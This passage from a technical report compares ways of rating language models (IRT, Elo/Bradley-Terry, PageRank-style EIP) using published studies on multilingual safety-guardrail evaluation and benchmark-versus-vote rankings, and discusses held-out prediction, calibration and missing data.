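The agreement is much weaker in a study of safety across languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 61 model configurations 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages, repeated each prompt ten times, and collected 1.9 million responses. The configurations were only 16 base models run with different sampling settings, such as a high or low temperature. GPT-5.2 judged whether each response was safe.

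The usual safety measure is the jailbreak success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer. Safety rankings based on this rate and on IRT ability had a rank correlation of only 0.81, and 43% of the configurations differed by ten places or more between the two rankings. The study also fitted a Bradley-Terry model that treats each response as a match and gives every configuration one rating. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.806 with IRT ability.

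At first sight, this looks like evidence that Elo-style ratings and IRT can differ a lot. The difference comes mostly from what the IRT model in this study measures. It extends 2PL with terms for language:

P(safe response) = 1 / (1 + e^−a_i(θ_j + δ_jL − β_i − γ_L − τ_iL))

- θ_j is configuration j's safety in English.
- δ_jL is how much safer or less safe it is in language L than in English.
- β_i is the difficulty of prompt i in English, and a_i its discrimination.
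- γ_L is the general difficulty of language L.
- τ_iL is the extra difficulty of prompt i in language L, for instance because of a bad translation. (One Bengali prompt asked how to warm up a car instead of how to hot-wire it.)

The ranking uses θ alone, which describes behaviour in English, whereas the jailbreak rate pools all ten languages. Two constructed models show how this can reverse an order:

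| | Unsafe in English | Unsafe in each of nine other languages | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 10% | 9.4% |
| Model B | 8% | 8% | 8.0% |

Both rankings are correct, because A is safer in English and B is safer overall. Safety does vary by language in the data. The Grok configurations gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts but only 12.3% of the Bengali ones, while GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

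Three further results in the study support this explanation. When Zhang and colleagues compared the raw rate in each language with the ability for that language (θ + δ), weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was above 0.90 in all ten. When they made each of the other nine languages the reference in turn, the resulting ability rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 with one another, so the choice of reference language alone changes the rank of many configurations. Abilities from 1PL and 2PL had a Pearson correlation of 0.977, so differences in discrimination can explain little of the disagreement.

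That last figure is also the most relevant for choosing between Elo and a fuller IRT model, because an Elo rating fitted to models' results against questions is a 1PL ability. On these data, letting discrimination vary between questions changed the abilities only slightly.

The 43% figure makes the changes in rank look larger than they are, because different settings of the same base model usually had almost the same ability and moved through the ranking together. A configuration that overtakes three base models with four settings each gains 12 places, but in a ranking of the 16 base models the same change would be three places.

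### A score that does reward hard questions

Some researchers want a ranking that gives more credit for hard questions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, built one on the idea behind PageRank, the method that Google developed to rank web pages. EIP stands for Empirical Interaction Propagation. It is neither Elo nor IRT, and it works as follows:

1. Leave out the questions that all models solved or all failed, and give every remaining question and every model a starting score.
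2. Divide each model's score equally among the questions it failed. The total a question receives is its new difficulty.
3. Divide each question's score equally among the models that solved it. The total a model receives is its new competence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the scores settle. A small fixed amount for every model and question, called damping, guarantees that they do.

A question is hard if good models fail it, and a model is good if it solves hard questions that few others solve. The small response matrix from the start of this report shows how strong the effect can be. Model A solved questions 1, 2 and 3, model B solved 1 and 2, and model C solved 1 and 4. Without damping, the scores settle at these values:

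| | Accuracy | EIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 0.41 |
| Model B | 50% | 0.12 |
| Model C | 50% | 0.47 |

C comes first, although A solved more questions, because A's entire score goes to the one question it failed, question 4, which only C solved. The order stays the same with a damping factor of 0.85, the usual value for PageRank. A Rasch fit would put A first, with B and C tied.

Kendall's rank correlation between EIP scores and accuracy was 0.849 for 30 models on 35,550 questions from six benchmarks. This correlation is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the rankings disagreed on about 33 of the 435 pairs. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro had a higher EIP score than GPT-4o but a lower accuracy.

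One of the reversals shows how this approach could reward lucky guesses. Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model with an accuracy of 20.2%, ranked above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, which had 30.5%. The paper attributes this to Qwen's 5.5% success rate on hard questions, compared with 2.4% for DeepSeek. But three of the six benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, where random guessing succeeds 10% to 25% of the time, so both rates could come largely from guessing. To account for guessing, the 3PL model gives the least credit for a right answer to a question far above a language model's level, while EIP tends to give the most.

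Zhang and colleagues compared EIP's difficulty scores with human judgments. The scores agreed with the consensus of 20 people 90% of the time, compared with 50% for 1PL, 51% for 2PL and 63% for a method called Simple Rank. Agreement with individual people was lower, between 37% and 74% for the ten listed in the main table.

The comparison with IRT is hard to trust. If Simple Rank orders questions by how many models solved them, as its name suggests, a properly fitted 1PL model should have produced the same order and the same 63%. The 13-point difference suggests a poor fit or a different treatment of ties. EIP would still be well ahead if IRT had matched Simple Rank's 63%. But people's sense of difficulty is a doubtful standard for rating language models, because people and models can find different problems hard.

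### Votes compared with benchmarks

Votes measure preference and benchmarks measure correctness, so the two need not agree perfectly. How well they agree depends heavily on which models are compared.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, tested 12 models on 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. They compared the resulting rankings with one that combined two voting sites, Chatbot Arena and OpenCompass Arena. They also tried smaller sets of questions, among them the 1,000 that gave the most information about ability according to an IRT fit. The paper reports only Kendall correlations, but its values match comparisons of ten models and of the seven stronger ones, which gives these numbers of pairs in opposite orders:

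| Questions | Kendall, ten models | Pairs in opposite orders | Kendall, seven stronger models | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 41,871 | 0.64 | 8 of 45 | 0.24 | 8 of 21 |
| 1,000 at random | 0.64 | 8 of 45 | 0.24 | 8 of 21 |
| 1,000 most informative | 0.69 | 7 of 45 | 0.90 | 1 of 21 |

With all the questions, every disagreement was between two strong models. Adding three weak models raised the correlation from 0.24 to 0.64 because votes and benchmarks both rank weak models low, but the benchmarks ordered the strong models no better than before. A high correlation between a benchmark and Arena is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how wide a range of models it covers.

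A correlation of 0.24 among seven models is almost no evidence of agreement, since a random order would do at least as well 28% of the time. A random order would reach 0.90 only about once in 700 tries, so choosing informative questions probably helped. But it may have made the ranking of weak models less reliable, because questions chosen to separate strong models can be poor at ranking weak ones. If the same 1,000 questions were used for both comparisons, six of the seven disagreements among the ten models involved a weak one.

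The result also needs checking on new models, because Zhou and colleagues used answers from the same models they then ranked to choose the questions. Those models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5, date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact correlations may not hold for current ones.

Votes and benchmarks can agree poorly on the best models even if both measure exactly the same ability. Suppose they do, and the true ratings of the leading models have a standard deviation of 10 points. If each method's random errors also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected Pearson correlation between the two sets of ratings is only 0.5. With errors of 5 points, it is 0.8. An analyst should work out how much of a disagreement random error would produce before attributing it to voters' taste for style or to leaked test questions.

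### Predicting answers that the fit has not seen

Testing methods on held-out answers can reveal differences that rank correlation misses. Zhou and colleagues trained several IRT models on 60% of the answers, used another 20% to decide when to stop training, and tested them on the remaining 20%. Their method, PSN-IRT, uses one neural network to estimate each language model's ability and another to estimate each question's parameters, then combines these estimates in an ordinary IRT equation. The fullest version, 4PL, extends 3PL by capping the probability of a correct answer, to allow for questions that even the best models sometimes miss. The last column below gives the Kendall correlation between ability rankings from two halves of the test answers.

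| Method | Hidden answers predicted correctly | AUC | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1PL, maximum likelihood | 72.2% | 0.697 | 1.00 |
| 4PL, maximum likelihood | 72.1% | 0.701 | 0.97 |
| 1PL, neural networks | 79.5% | 0.847 | 0.91 |
| 4PL, neural networks | 80.0% | 0.849 | 1.00 |

The ordinary 1PL fit produced rankings as stable as the best network's and more stable than the 1PL network's, but its predictions were much worse than those of either network.

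Most of the improvement came from the fitting method, because the networks gained over seven percentage points with the same 1PL equation. The three extra parameters of 4PL added only another half a point. The fitting method probably mattered so much because each question had about seven training answers. Maximum likelihood gives an infinite difficulty to any question on which all seven answers agree, whereas stopping a network's training early keeps the estimates moderate. A prior on difficulty might be a simpler way to achieve much of the same gain, but the study's Bayesian fits did not achieve it, reaching at most 73.0%.

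Which answers to hide depends on how people will use the ratings. The guardrail study tried three ways:

- **A random fifth of the answers.** The IRT model had an average AUC of 0.939, against 0.894 for the best simpler method.
- **All answers in one language.** It still reached 0.875, while methods that relied on each language's average rate did no better than chance.
- **All answers from one developer's models.** Here the IRT model lost, with 0.834 against 0.863 for simply looking up how often other models had responded safely to the same prompt in the same language.

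The last result makes sense, because the fit has no ability estimate for a model that was not in its data. Only the prompt estimates are then useful, and a plain average of past results can estimate those well. An analyst who wants to predict a new model's results should first have it answer some of the questions.

### Calibration

AUC depends only on whether right answers get higher predicted chances than wrong ones, so it can fail to show that ratings are too far apart or too close together. Rank correlation never shows this, because it depends only on the order of the ratings. Suppose A's true lead over B is 191 points, which means A wins 75% of their split questions. Joint estimation with only these two models would double the lead to 382 points. The order would still be correct, but anyone using the ratings to estimate how often A wins would get 90% instead of 75%.

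The error does increase the loss introduced earlier, the average of −ln p for the answers that occurred. The loss per split question rises from 0.56 when the prediction is the correct 75% to 0.65 when it is 90%, which is not much better than the 0.69 from always predicting 50%.

A calibration check shows where the predicted chances are wrong. The analyst groups the held-out answers by their predicted chance of being correct, then compares each group's average prediction with its share of correct answers. If answers given a chance near 90% are correct only 75% of the time, and those given a chance near 10% are correct 25% of the time, the ratings are too spread out.

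The observed rates against which predictions are tested are also noisy. In the guardrail study, the predicted chance of a safe response typically differed from the observed rate by 13.6 percentage points. If the observed rate comes from ten responses and the true chance is 90%, random variation alone produces a typical difference of 9.5 points, so some of the error would remain even with a perfect model.

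### Stability when questions are missing

Accuracy and fitted ratings rank models in the same order when every model has answered every question, but the rankings can differ when answers are missing. To compare the two methods, an analyst can delete some answers from a complete response matrix, recompute accuracy and ratings from the rest, and check which comes closer to the result from the full matrix.

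The effect of deletions depends on their pattern. If each model keeps a random tenth of 1,000 questions, accuracy remains fair on average but becomes noisier, partly because some models draw easier questions. Suppose a model's average chance of success is 50%, and its chances on individual questions have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Its accuracy on 100 random questions then has a standard error of about 5 points. A method that uses known question difficulties can correct for which questions the model drew and reduce the error to about 4 points. Achieving the same reduction with accuracy alone would take 56 more questions. The gain is smaller when the difficulties are rough estimates from a few models.

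Deleting answers at random distorts accuracy least, but real gaps are seldom random. Developers may skip expensive questions, or a benchmark may add harder ones after older models have taken it. A more realistic test would delete answers in the pattern expected in practice, such as the hardest third of the questions for half of the models. Those models' accuracy will then rise, while ratings should change much less if a single scale fits the answers.

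A stable ranking can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that EIP's ranking of questions hardly changed when they removed any single model (a rank correlation of 0.998), and in the guardrail study, abilities estimated from two halves of the data had a Pearson correlation of 0.995. These figures show that random noise is small, but an error that affects every subset of the data in the same way would not lower them.
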